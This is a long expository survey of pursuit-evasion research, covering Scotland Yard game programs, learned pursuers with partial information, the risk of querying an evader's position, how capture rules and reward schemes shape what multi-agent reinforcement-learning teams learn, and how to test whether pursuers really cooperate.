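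Lu and colleagues compared two ways of using this information, with pursuers that could see only two steps along the graph. Under one rule, the pursuers prepare for the worst point on the list, and under the other, they average over the belief. On the map from the board game Scotland Yard, pursuers caught the evader in 44% of games with the worst-case rule and 63% with the averaging rule. The averaging rule did better on all ten maps. When the list is long, some point on it is always far away, and the worst-case rule can leave the pursuers waiting at resting places because no move seems to help. With the averaging rule, success on the Scotland Yard map rose to 95% when the pursuers could see three steps and 100% when they could see four.

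### Scotland Yard

In Scotland Yard, published in 1983, a team of detectives has 24 rounds to catch a fugitive called Mr X on a map of London, where taxi, bus and underground routes connect the stops. The detectives see his position only in certain rounds, but they see which kind of transport he uses in every round.

Mr X sees the whole board, but he still has to keep track of what the detectives know. If he reveals his position at a stop and then takes the underground, he may get further away, but the detectives can rule out every place that isn't one underground ride from that stop. A taxi may not take him as far, but it may leave them more places to consider. A good move therefore depends on both his actual position and the positions the detectives can't rule out.

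Programs have often handled hidden positions by sampling. They pick a few places where the fugitive might be, plan as if each were known to be correct, and combine the plans. PimBot, for years the strongest Scotland Yard program, uses this method. The method's weakness is that it assigns no value to learning where the fugitive is, because the detectives already know this in every imagined game.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combines search and self-play with a method that accounts for hidden information. The program plans from public information and the probabilities of everything hidden. For each possible move, it keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much better that move would have done than the program's actual mixture of moves. It plays moves in proportion to their positive regret. If the totals for three moves are 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first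 with probability 3/4, the second with probability 1/4 and never the third. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these mixtures approaches an equilibrium. Since the full game is too large to search, a neural network trained in self-play estimates the value of positions further ahead.

Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, although PimBot ran 10 million simulations per search and Student of Games only 400. PimBot did no better with 10 million simulations than with one million, so its method, rather than a lack of computing, seems to have limited its play. The winning margin is modest, however, and the result concerns only reasoning about hidden positions, because the program treats the detectives as a single player and they never have to coordinate.

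### Learned pursuers on city maps

The table of D values takes a long time to compute for a large map, and it becomes useless if a street closes. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 300 maps, half of them artificial and half from real cities, and tested it on maps it had not seen. The two pursuers could see two steps and received the belief as part of their input. They trained against the evader that plays from the table, and the learning procedure steered them towards the moves the averaging rule would choose. On a map of about 2,000 points, computing the table took 139 seconds, while the network chose a move in about a hundredth of a second.

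The evader escaped much more often when it knew the pursuers' next move before choosing its own than when both sides chose at the same time. This advantage cut the learned pursuers' success rate from 92% to 25% on a map of the Bund in Shanghai, and from 100% to 76% on the Scotland Yard map. Letting the pursuers see four steps instead of two made up for much of this loss, raising their success rate against the better-informed evader to 82% on the Bund map and 99% on the Scotland Yard map.

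For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained pursuers with PSRO, a standard method in which agents repeatedly learn to beat a growing collection of opponents. These pursuers trained on the test maps but never caught the better-informed evader on the Scotland Yard map. The comparison is a little uneven, since the new method had exact solutions to learn from and PSRO did not. But against an evader trained specifically to beat them, the new method's pursuers won more than half of their games on only five of the ten maps.

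### When asking for the evader's position is dangerous

In the games so far, the pursuers can look without penalty. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a pursuer can ask its control unit where the evader is, but asking also reveals the pursuer's own position. Both sides then receive a slightly inaccurate report of where the other is, and the evader shoots. If the pursuer stays silent, neither side sees the other.

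The pursuer wins by coming within the capture radius. It loses if a shot eliminates it or if time runs out. The probability that a shot succeeds is

p = 2^(−d/r_e)

where d is the distance between the players and r_e is the shooting radius, the distance at which the probability is 50%. With a shooting radius of 100 metres, the risk is 12.5% at 300 metres, 25% at 200 and 84% at 25. Even distant queries add up: a pursuer that asks ten times from 300 metres has only a 26% chance of surviving. The evader does not decide whether to shoot. It fires whenever the pursuer reveals itself, and it earns no reward for a hit.

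In an earlier version of the paper, La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025) give the settings. The arena is a square with one-kilometre sides, the capture radius is 25 metres, and the shooting radius varies from 25 to 100 metres. The evader's speed ranges from 0.1 to 4 times the pursuer's. The pursuer gains 1,000 points for a capture and loses 100 if the evader shoots it. It also receives small penalties for time, steering and hitting the boundary, but none for asking.

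The learned pursuer, called SHADOW, has three modules:

- a navigation module, which steers;
- a query module, which decides at each step whether to ask for the evader's position;
- an opponent model, which estimates where the evader is while the pursuer is silent, and how uncertain that estimate is.

The opponent model works from the evader's last known position and the time since then. It learns by minimising

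|s − s′| / (2σ + ε) + ½ log(σ + ε)

where s is the evader's true position, s′ the estimate, σ the stated uncertainty and ε a tiny constant. A large σ reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate but adds a penalty of its own. For a given error, the total is lowest when σ is about equal to the error, so the module learns to state how far off it is likely to be. All three modules have a memory of earlier observations. When neither player had one, the pursuer won only 11.2% of games.

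The evader has the same design without the query module. La Gatta and colleagues trained the agents for 20,000 games and then tested each type of pursuer in 500 games against the SHADOW evader.

| Pursuer | Wins | Shot | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADOW | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |
| Asks every 30 steps | 54.6% | 43.9% | 1.5% |
| Asks every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Asks every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
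| P-DQN (another learning method) | 39.6% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| Never asks | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |

A pursuer that asks at sensible intervals wins about three times as often as one that never asks, so the information is clearly worth the risk. SHADOW, which chooses when to ask, won 310 of 500 games, compared with 288 for the best fixed schedule, a lead of 4.4 percentage points. La Gatta and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but a simple comparison of the two win counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the lead could well be due to chance.

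The case for a learned policy is stronger in other respects. A fixed schedule must be set correctly in advance, and asking every 50 steps instead of every 40 cuts the win rate by more than half. Against an evader trained with P-DQN, SHADOW won 37% of games and the fixed schedule won 17%. Against another type of evader, the fixed schedule won slightly more games than SHADOW, 32% to 29%. It isn't surprising that a schedule is hard to beat, since La Gatta and colleagues cite a proof by Huang and Zhu that asking at regular intervals is optimal in a simpler game where the pursuer can't be shot.

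SHADOW queries at irregular intervals. Its reported uncertainty tends to rise over the 20 steps before a query, but shows no such trend before steps when it does not query. In one example game, the evader gets away at first, then the pursuer queries several times in quick succession and traps it in a corner.

SHADOW gets shot in 35% of games, largely because of how the rewards are set. The reward for a capture is ten times the penalty for being shot, which makes considerable risks worthwhile. P-DQN's pursuer rarely gets shot but often runs out of time. Ignoring the penalties for time and steering, SHADOW scores higher than P-DQN only if the penalty for being shot is less than about 730 points. If the pursuer were an expensive drone or had a person on board, the more cautious policy might be preferable. La Gatta and colleagues note that SHADOW could learn to play more safely if the rewards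 put more weight on survival.

The players' relative speed had no significant effect on how often the pursuer won, which is surprising given the last section. One likely reason is that the evader can't see a silent pursuer, so it doesn't know which way to run and speed helps it less. Turning may matter too. Both players have the same maximum sideways acceleration, so a player that moves twice as fast needs a turning circle four times as wide.

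### Opponent models

SHADOW's estimate of the evader's position is one kind of opponent model. La Gatta and colleagues tested the value of opponent models by training pairs of agents in which both sides, one side or neither had one. The evader's model estimates where the pursuer is while it is silent.

| Who has an opponent model | Pursuer wins | Pursuer shot | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.2% | 52.8% | 0% |
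| Pursuer only | 65.8% | 32.2% | 2.0% |
| Evader only | 17.0% | 38.4% | 44.6% |
| Both | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

Each side does better with a model, but how much better depends on whether its opponent has one. Giving the evader a model cuts the pursuer's win rate by 30 percentage points if the pursuer has none, but by only 4 if it has one. A pursuer without a model has to query more often, and each query reveals the pursuer's position to the evader. The pursuer queries in 24% of steps when neither side has a model, compared with 15% when only the pursuer has one. Each pair was trained separately, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training.

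An opponent model can also include how the opponent chooses its moves. In the corridor example, the pursuers assumed that all the evader's moves were equally likely. When Lu and colleagues replaced this assumption with the true policy of an evader trained to beat their pursuers, the pursuers' success rate rose from 73% to 99% on the Scotland Yard map and from 23% to 54% on the Bund map. When the pursuers kept the original assumption but updated their belief only every second step, their success rate fell to 34% and 13% respectively.

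In practice, the pursuers have to work out the opponent's policy during the chase, and they may get it wrong. *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues, 2025) simulates two drones chasing a third through a city. One pursuer flies high and has a wide view. Only the other can make the capture, but it flies low, where buildings block its view. The two pursuers share what they see.

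The drones trained against two evaders. The basic evader follows a fixed policy, and one pair of pursuer policies learned to catch it. The advanced evader learned to escape from that pair, and a second pair then learned to catch the advanced evader. Using the pair trained against the evader they faced, the drones won 80% of games against the basic evader and 60% against the advanced one. When they chose the wrong opponent model and used the other pair, they won only 10% and 3%, respectively.

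Kalanther and colleagues then added a classifier that predicts from the game in progress which evader the pursuers are facing and switches them to the matching policies. When the pursuers started with the wrong pair of policies, the classifier raised their win rate from 3% to 28% against the advanced evader and from 10% to 18% against the basic one. When they started with the right pair, their win rate stayed at 80% against the basic evader but fell from 60% to 45% against the advanced one, because the classifier sometimes switched them away from the right policies. Averaged over the four cases, the win rate rose only from about 38% to 43%. The classifier had been 98% accurate in training, but the pursuers never changed policy in those games, so games with switching differed from its training data. Both evaders were also in the training data, and a new kind of evader would presumably be harder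 to identify.

### The price of information

La Gatta and colleagues also define a "critical information acquisition cost", the highest fee per query at which some equilibrium still gives the pursuer an expected payoff of at least zero. Finding it would mean solving the game again for every possible fee, so they calculate a simpler figure, the pursuer's expected payoff when queries are free divided by the expected number of queries. If a pursuer averages 400 points and eight queries, the figure is 50. With any fee below 50, it could keep playing the same way and still expect a positive payoff.

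The figure was 31.5 points when neither side had an opponent model, 52.1 when only the pursuer had one, 13.1 when only the evader did and 42.3 when both did. A pursuer with a model wins more often and makes fewer queries, so it could tolerate a larger points deduction for each one.

The proof that the simpler figure never exceeds the true cost assumes that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which isn't the case in this game, and that the players are in equilibrium, which training doesn't guarantee. A higher figure also doesn't mean a better pursuer. P-DQN's pursuer has a higher figure than SHADOW's because it asks so rarely, but it wins far fewer games. The critical cost would also, by definition, be infinite for any pursuer that could expect a positive payoff without ever asking, because no fee could push that payoff below zero.

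The more usual measure of a piece of information is the difference between what a player can achieve with it and without it. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to the hider. A hider puts a treasure in one of several places, and a seeker visits them in some order. The hider wants the seeker to travel as far as possible before finding the treasure. After watching the seeker's first few stops, the hider may move the treasure once, at a cost c, to a place the seeker hasn't visited.

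In one example from Surve and colleagues, there are three places, the treasure is at place 2, and moving it costs the hider 1. The hider sees the seeker go to place 1 first. If the seeker goes to place 2 next, moving the treasure to place 3 lengthens the search from 2.41 to 4.41, a gain of 1 after the cost. If the seeker goes to place 3 next, the same move shortens the search and the hider still incurs the cost. Surve and colleagues judge each choice by its worst case, so seeing the first move is worth nothing to the hider here. Seeing it does help if the treasure is at place 3 and the seeker goes to place 2 first, because the seeker's equilibrium strategy then allows only one continuation, to place 3 and then place 1. Moving the treasure to place 1 gains the hider 0.41 after the cost.

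Surve and colleagues prove that the expected value of a look is at most c\* − c, where c is the hider's penalty for moving and c\* is the most that a free move could gain on any route the seeker might take. In this example c\* is 2, so a hider gains nothing from looking if the penalty is 2 or more. They also argue that a later look is never worth more than an earlier one, because fewer unvisited places remain. That seems doubtful as a general rule, because a later look also rules out more of the seeker's possible routes, and their proof does not appear to allow for this.

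## How does the definition of capture change what agents learn?

In the opening game, a capture radius of one square let a single pursuer catch an evader that had taken three pursuers working together to catch. The definition of capture matters even more when the agents learn, because most of a pursuer's reward usually comes from captures. The rule for when the evader counts as caught is easy to confuse with the rule for which pursuers get a reward for the capture.

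### Capture rules

*MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a set of grid games for learning agents, uses the two common capture rules for grids. Under occupation, a pursuer catches the evader by entering its square. Under surrounding, the pursuers catch the evader when they and any walls or obstacles block every square it could move to.

In a continuous arena the usual rule is a capture radius, sometimes with a further condition. Yan, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles*, also require a clear line between the two players, so a pursuer cannot catch an evader through a wall. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each pursuing drone a rigid round net that hangs below it and tilts with it. The evader's centre has to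 come within a set distance of the net, so a drone that flies very close with its net at the wrong angle does not catch the evader.

In a reach-avoid game, the evader must reach a goal region as well as avoid capture. The pursuers win by catching it or by keeping it out of the region forever, so they can win every game without a capture, and an evader that only keeps its distance loses. Yan and colleagues find that two pursuers can keep one evader out, even with obstacles in the arena, if the pursuers are faster than the evader, can see the whole goal region and start in suitable positions.

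These rules can give different results for the same position. Suppose the evader is on c3 of the five-by-five board, the pursuers are on b3, c4 and d3, and it is the evader's turn.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capture radius of one square | Caught | Three pursuers are next to the evader |
| Occupation | Not caught | All three are one step short |
| Surrounding | Not caught | c2 is free |
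| A net on the pursuer's front | Depends | b3 must face east, c4 south or d3 west |
| Keeping the evader out of c5 | Pursuers can win | The pursuer on c4 can step back to c5 and stay there |
| Keeping the evader out of c1 | Evader can win, unless a pursuer catches it by standing next to it | It needs two moves, and no pursuer can get to c1 first |

Surrounding an evader takes four pursuers in the open, three at a wall and two in a corner. Occupation takes only one, although a lone pursuer can't force it on a square grid against a good evader. Sun and colleagues chose team sizes that reflect this difference, with 8 pursuers against 30 evaders under occupation and 20 pursuers against 5 evaders under surrounding.

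Counting the evader's neighbouring squares can still badly underestimate how many pursuers a team needs. Jungeblut and Ueckerdt (2023), in *Cops and Robber*, compare landing on the evader with surrounding it on graphs. On a planar graph, three pursuers are always enough to land on the evader, and seven are always enough to surround it if it may not enter a pursuer's point. The gap is larger on some other graphs, such as two groups of ten points with every point joined to all ten in the other group. Two pursuers, one in each group, can catch the evader there on their next move, but surrounding it takes ten. Jungeblut and Ueckerdt also construct graphs in which no point has more than three neighbours and two pursuers can always catch the evader, yet the number needed to surround it grows without limit from graph to graph. Three pursuers are enough to occupy all the points next to the evader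 in these graphs, but the team needs the others to force it to a point where they can do so.

Pursuers can also surround an evader when capture is defined by distance. In the simulations by Patra and colleagues, a ring of pursuers confines the evader until one of them comes within 0.3 metres of it, which counts as capture.

### Who gets the reward

Changing the pursuers' rewards can change what they learn even when the capture rule stays the same. In PettingZoo's *Pursuit*, a popular benchmark from a software library of multi-agent games, eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16-by-16 board. According to its documentation, each pursuer that helps to surround an evader earns 5 points, and a pursuer earns 0.01 points each time it touches one. The touching reward gives pursuers something to learn from before their first capture. But a pursuer that touched an evader in every one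 of the game's 500 rounds would earn 5 points without a partner, as much as for a capture. *SCoUT* (2026) trains teams of up to 100 pursuers on the same game with the same surrounding rule but gives no reward for touching, so its pursuers earn no points until they complete a capture.

Rewards can also mislead a learner when they depend on something it didn't do. In *Pursuit*, the evaders move after the pursuers, so a pursuer could gain points because of where an evader happened to move next. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) reports that after such rewards were removed, pursuers trained with one learning method collected 22% more reward on average. *PettingZoo* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, reports a gain of 16% with another method.

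An individual reward goes only to the pursuer that makes the capture, which encourages every pursuer to run at the evader. A shared reward gives all pursuers the same amount, so a pursuer can gain as much by blocking an exit as by chasing. But a pursuer that did nothing useful also gets the reward, which makes it harder to learn which actions helped.

Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained teams of up to three pursuers with individual or shared rewards. If the pursuers could accelerate at least as hard as the evader, even a lone pursuer caught it in nearly every game, and partners added little. At 80% of the evader's acceleration, a lone pursuer rarely succeeded, and the type of reward changed how teams moved. Two pursuers with individual rewards both chased the evader, whereas with a shared reward one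 chased it while the other took a different route and blocked its escape.

Tsutsui and colleagues measured this by mapping how often each player was in each part of the arena. With individual rewards, the two pursuers' maps had correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 with the evader's map. With a shared reward, the correlation was 0.65 for the chaser and only 0.01 for the blocker, which spent much of its time in one area. (A division of roles like this is suggestive, but it takes further tests to establish that a team is cooperating.)

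### Uneven captures in a team with a shared reward

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, also compared the two kinds of reward. They trained three pursuers while lowering the speed ratio from 1.2 to 0.4. Pursuers with individual rewards began to fail once the ratio fell to 1. Pursuers with a shared reward maintained their success rate until the ratio reached 0.5. That ratio is well below the 0.87 that three pursuers need to block every direction under point capture, so they probably succeeded partly because the evader followed a fixed rule and never learned.

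In the successful teams, one pursuer made most of the captures in tests at equal speed, while the other two herded the evader towards it. Nobody assigned these roles, and which pursuer became the capturer was a by-product of training.

Grupen and colleagues call this outcome unfair and measure it with mutual information:

I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z)

Here R is the reward credited to a pursuer, Z is the pursuer's identity and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is how much knowing a pursuer's identity reduces our uncertainty about its captures. Suppose we pick one of three pursuers at random after a capture and ask whether it was the capturer. If the same pursuer makes every capture, knowing which one we picked gives us the answer, and the measure is about 0.92 bits. If all three are equally likely to make the capture, knowing which one we picked doesn't help, and the measure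 is zero. It is also zero if the team never makes a capture, so a low value has to be read alongside the success rate.

"Unfair" is a slightly odd word here. Under a shared reward, every pursuer receives the full amount whoever makes the capture, so the two helpers lose nothing. The unevenness would matter if credit for the capture brought some further benefit, or if helping had drawbacks that the reward left out, such as fuel use or a risk of damage.

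Grupen and colleagues evened out the captures by making all three pursuers use an identical policy, but the success rate dropped sharply once the speed ratio fell below 0.9. A gentler version only penalised the pursuers for acting differently from one another. It reduced the success rate little or not at all down to a ratio of 0.8, and then by increasing amounts as the pursuers became slower. It hardly matters who does which job when the evader is easy to catch, but the team does better against a harder evader if each pursuer has practised one role.

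### Wolfpack

A pursuer's reward can also depend on where it is when another pursuer makes the capture. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in Wolfpack, an early experiment in which two learning pursuers chase one evader on a grid. Either pursuer can capture the evader alone by touching it. Every pursuer within a certain distance of the capture then gets a reward, which grows with the number of pursuers within that distance. In the game's story, two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

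Leibo and colleagues use "capture radius" to mean how close a pursuer must be to a capture to be rewarded for it. The radius doesn't affect whether the evader is caught. When they increased either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture, more captures happened with both pursuers close by. In some cases the pursuers learned to find each other first and then hunt together, and in others one learned to find the evader and wait for its partner before touching it.

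Waiting has a cost, because agents discount later rewards. If a joint capture pays k times as much as a lone one and the discount factor is γ, waiting w steps for a partner is worthwhile when

kγʷ > 1

With a bonus of k = 2 and γ = 0.99, the default in the experiment, a pursuer should be willing to wait up to 68 steps. This estimate ignores the chance that the evader escapes and the captures the pursuer could have made while waiting. By this reasoning, pursuers that discount the future less should cooperate more, but Leibo and colleagues found that these pursuers hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, and don't explain why.

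They also checked whether the pursuers had an incentive to hunt alone. They took pursuers that had learned with a large distance and bonus as cooperators, and pursuers that had learned with small ones as lone hunters, and paired them in every combination. Let R be the average reward when both cooperate and P the reward when both hunt alone. In a mixed pair, let T be the lone hunter's reward and S the cooperator's. The act of catching the evader was the same in every setting, but the incentives differed. Some settings were a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S, so each pursuer gains by hunting alone whatever its partner does, although both would be better off cooperating. In others, R was greater than T but P was still greater than S, so a pursuer does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and worse if its partner hunts alone.

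Incentives and network size both affected how pursuers hunted. Pursuers with larger neural networks hunted alone less often, probably because lone hunting is easier to learn, since a lone hunter can ignore where its partner is. A team that fails to cooperate may therefore have the right reward but too small a network, or too little training, to learn to cooperate.

Many other experiments reward a pursuer for being near the evader. Sun and colleagues give 10 points for a capture and 0.1 for each step next to an evader, and subtract 0.05 for every step before the game ends. A pursuer that only stays next to an evader gains a net 0.05 per step, and would need 200 such steps to earn as much as one capture. That margin seems safe, but a larger bonus for being close could easily teach pursuers to follow evaders without catching them.

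### Collisions and endings

Surrounding an evader brings the pursuers close together, so the rule for two pursuers trying to enter the same square matters. Sun and colleagues allow three outcomes: both enter and carry on, both bounce back, or both disappear, as colliding drones might. In round 2 of the opening game, the evader is on c2, C reaches d2, and A and B both head for c3. If A and B can share the square, the evader can still leave through b2 or c1. If they bounce back, it can also leave through c3. If they disappear, it faces only C.

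The same question arises when a pursuer and an evader collide. The evader may be eaten, both may crash, or both may bounce off. A pursuer and an evader on neighbouring squares may also try to swap places in the same step. If the software allows this, the evader gets through a line of pursuers that looked closed. Sun and colleagues forbid such swaps.

Published experiments often leave these details out. Sun and colleagues criticise several popular environments, including *Pursuit*, because agents in them get no feedback when team-mates try to enter the same square. They add that studies using such environments rarely report how often agents collide. Bugs in how software carries out supposedly simultaneous moves can also bias the outcome.

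Penalties don't necessarily stop the collisions. In the surrounding game, Sun and colleagues deducted 12 points for a collision and awarded 10 for a capture. Over more than 1,000 rounds of training, the pursuers became much better at catching evaders, but they also collided more as their captures became more efficient, and the collisions never disappeared completely. Colliding pursuers could share a square and carry on in this version, so the capture rate alone would not have revealed collisions that might have wrecked a team of real robots with the same policy.

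Rules for ending the game have a similar effect. In some of the *MatrixWorld* games, a surrounded evader disappears and its captors can go after the next one. In others it stays on the board, so holding five evaders in the open at once takes 20 pursuers. A small team could do very well under the first rule but be unable to finish under the second.

### Drones with nets

Gavin and Bronz's study shows how closely learned tactics can follow the details of how capture is defined. Three drones chase a fourth in a simulated arena measuring 32 by 32 by 16 metres. All four can manoeuvre equally well. The pursuers have ten seconds to capture the evader, and a crash ends the game.

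At first the evader learned to fly close to the walls, because the pursuers lost points for leaving the arena and tended to keep away from its edges. Gavin and Bronz responded by penalising only the evader for leaving a central region of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, about 5% of the arena's volume. The pursuers then learned to exploit this penalty. They spread out, pushed the evader towards the edge of its region and caught it as it avoided crossing its boundary.

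Each pursuer earns 10 points for a capture, whichever one makes it. A drone that crashes or leaves the arena loses 30, and pursuers that collide with each other lose 10. No drone is rewarded when an opponent crashes, because drones might otherwise learn to cause crashes instead of chasing and evading. Two studies of one-against-one drone chases follow the same principle. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives no reward for an opponent's failure, and *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) gives none when an opponent leaves the arena.

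The trained pursuers caught the strongest evader in 88.4% of 10,000 games. They learned to turn as much of the net as possible towards it. Often one drone sped up to make a first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready for a second attempt. All three used the same policy network, so drones with identical policies can still do different jobs within one chase. A shared policy only stops a particular drone from doing the same job in every chase, which may be why Grupen and colleagues' identical pursuers shared their captures so evenly.

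The drones rarely encircled the evader, although they did close in from all sides when they happened to be well placed. Gavin and Bronz suggest two reasons. Early in training the evader was easy to catch by chasing it directly, and the pursuers may have kept doing so. The small central region also left the evader few ways out, so there was less need to surround it. The capture rule probably contributed too, since one net is enough and the pursuers lose points every second. Gavin and Bronz describe these tactics from recorded chases without counting them, so it is unclear how rare encirclement was.

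The success rate depends heavily on a boundary that does not physically exist. A real intruder would face no penalty for flying out of the central region, and pursuers that rely on it turning back might let it escape. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that the restriction is a strong assumption and suggest that a bigger arena might lead to more encirclement.

### Comparing capture rates

Two capture rates are comparable only if they share the same definition of capture, the same arena and the same number of pursuers. Even the edges of the board matter. In *Multi-agent Coordination Algorithms for Pursuit-Evasion* (Sun, 2023), an evader runs straight north with equally fast pursuers behind it. They never catch it on an endless plane, but on a toroidal board, where opposite edges connect, some of them can turn round and meet it from the front.

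A fair comparison of capture rates also requires the same evader and time limit. One version of Gavin and Bronz's pursuers caught one learned evader in 70.8% of games and another in only 17.7%. A team with a 0.5% chance of a capture at each step succeeds in about 39% of games limited to 100 steps and 92% of games limited to 500.

Papers also need to state what a capture percentage counts. A team that catches 27 of 30 evaders in every game has a capture rate of 90% if we count evaders, and 0% if we count games in which it caught them all. Crashes complicate the figures further. When three drones used a standard interception rule against Gavin and Bronz's best evader, they caught it in 2.9% of games, and it survived the full ten seconds in only 27.1%. Nearly all the other games ended because a pursuer crashed. Average capture times can mislead if they leave out failures, since a weak team that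 catches only easy evaders will look fast. Gavin and Bronz avoid this by counting every failed game as ten seconds.

Teams can be compared even if they were trained with different rewards. Grupen and colleagues compared individual and shared rewards by testing both teams in the same game and counting captures. The teams' total points would not have been comparable, because a capture by one pursuer adds points for all three under a shared reward but for only one under an individual reward.

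## When is a group chase real cooperation?

Three pursuers that start on different sides of an evader and each run straight at it will close in from three directions. This could look like a planned encirclement even if none of the pursuers could see the others. A high capture rate doesn't show cooperation either, since fast pursuers or a weak evader can produce one without teamwork.

A team cooperates when its members adapt their actions to one another's and the team does better because of it. They may adapt during the game, by watching each other, or during training, by learning complementary roles. Game theorists often reserve the word "cooperation" for cases where an agent gives something up to benefit another, such as a pursuer that forgoes a capture to block an exit. Most of the experiments below test only for cooperation in the broader sense, which researchers often call coordination.

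### Korf's simple pursuers

In *A Simple Solution to Pursuit Games* (1992), Richard Korf argued that pursuers rarely need to cooperate explicitly. His pursuers don't communicate or plan ahead. Each one scores the squares it could step to and moves to the best one. A square scores higher the closer it is to the evader and the farther it is from the nearest other pursuer, so the pursuers spread out as they close in. In one version, eight pursuers chased an evader on a grid where players could also move diagonally, and they caught it from all 1,000 random starting positions. The evader followed a fixed rule of moving as far as it could from the nearest pursuer.

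The result applies to a game that is fairly easy for the pursuers. Haynes and Sen (1996) point out in *Learning Cases to Resolve Conflicts and Improve Group Behavior* that the evader moves first and the pursuers then move one at a time, so two pursuers never step towards the same square at the same moment. Every pursuer also sees the whole board. When players could not move diagonally, the distance measure that had worked well left the pursuers circling the evader until it escaped.

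Haynes and Sen had all the agents move simultaneously. Four pursuers had to surround an evader on a 30 by 30 toroidal board, with no diagonal moves. Haynes and Sen tested each rule on 100 random starting positions, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Pursuers' rule | Caught an evader that stays still | Caught an evader that runs in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (step closer to the evader) | 3% | 2% |
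| Greedy, with better tie-breaking | 46% | 20% |
| The same, plus learned exceptions | 97% | 54% |

An evader that never moves offers no resistance, so the greedy pursuers failed because of one another. Typically one pursuer had already taken its place beside the evader and another wanted to get past it. The first would not yield and the second would not go round, because going round meant stepping away from the evader. The learning rule dealt with this directly. Whenever a team-mate's move stopped a pursuer from getting where it expected to go, it stored the situation as an exception and tried its next-best move when the same situation came up again. (The 2% is not a fixed property of greedy pursuit. Haynes and Sen also cite a 1995 test in which greedy pursuers caught the straight-line evader 22% of the time.)

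Korf's approach does better if the pursuers keep away from all their team-mates and not just the nearest. Reverte, Gallego and colleagues, in *Cooperation Strategies for Pursuit Games*, gave each pursuer the rule of stepping to the square with the lowest value of

f = d(square, evader) − k · Σ d(square, team-mate i)

where d is distance in steps and k, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly team-mates repel each other. Against scripted evaders on a toroidal board, this cut the average capture time from 490 steps to 50 when the pursuers could see everything, and from 3,007 to 1,049 when they could see only three squares away. Much of the gain came from avoiding collisions, which were very costly in this simulator because it moved colliding pursuers to random squares. When the pursuers also exchanged information about their intended moves, the capture time fell by roughly another 25 to 35%.

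So Korf had a point about communication and planning, at least in some versions of the game. But his pursuers do take account of their team-mates, because the designer wrote repulsion into their rule. A team that learned to do only this would still be coordinating a little.

### Comparing a team with greedy chasers

Researchers usually test for cooperation by checking whether a learned team outscores pursuers that simply chase. The result depends a good deal on which simple pursuers they choose. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, trained three pursuers and a slightly more capable evader together. They then froze the evader's policy and tested it against several teams, each for 1,000 games of 1,000 steps. "Chasers" ran at the evader's current position. "Interceptors" ran to the nearest point where they could meet it if it held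 its course. Both kinds ignored their team-mates.

Three chasers touched the evader 144 times in total, while three interceptors touched it 1,377 times. Better aim alone therefore raised the score almost tenfold. If a learned team had also scored 1,377, its lead over the chasers would have looked like teamwork, even though better aim was enough to explain it.

The learned pursuers touched the evader 99,700 times. Teamwork may account for some of that lead, but these pursuers had also played 100,000 training games against this particular evader and could have learned its habits. The evader ran in one of two distinct circling patterns when scripted pursuers chased it, but over a much broader area when chased by the learned pursuers it had trained with. The score doesn't show how much of the lead came from the pursuers' knowledge of the evader and how much from their knowledge of each other.

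Asher and colleagues note that greedy pursuers can beat cooperative ones under certain conditions, although cooperative methods often win against a sophisticated evader. A team that loses to greedy pursuers may therefore be coordinating in a game where coordination doesn't help.

### Hiding or replacing a team-mate

A more direct test is to remove each pursuer's view of its team-mates. If the capture rate falls, the pursuers were using that information, though perhaps only to avoid bumping into each other. A neural network may also play badly just because it was trained with an input it no longer receives. An experimenter can check for this by training a second team whose members never see each other and comparing the two teams.

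If the capture rate stays the same, the team may still be coordinating. For example, one pursuer might have learned always to guard the west and another always to guard the east. They coordinated these roles during training, so they don't need to watch each other during the chase.

Pursuers can also coordinate through the evader, with one making it turn and the other reacting to the turn. In *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen (2009) evolved each pursuer's neural network in a separate population and tested the pursuers together. This was more efficient than evolving one controller for the whole team. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) cite this study as evidence that when agents coordinate through their surroundings, their actions may show little connection to each other.

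Replacing a team-mate makes it possible to measure what partners add to each other. Atif and colleagues compare a trained pair with teams in which one or both members move at random. Let c(A, B) be the number of captures per step by trained pursuers A and B, and let R stand for a random mover. The gain from hunting together is

c(A, B) − c(A, R) − c(R, B) + c(R, R)

Suppose two random movers make 2 captures in 100 steps, and replacing one of them with either trained pursuer raises the total to 5. Each trained pursuer adds 3 captures, so two that hunt independently should make 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. If the trained pair makes 11, the 3 extra captures come from hunting together. If it makes 6, the two are probably getting in each other's way or wasting effort on the same evader.

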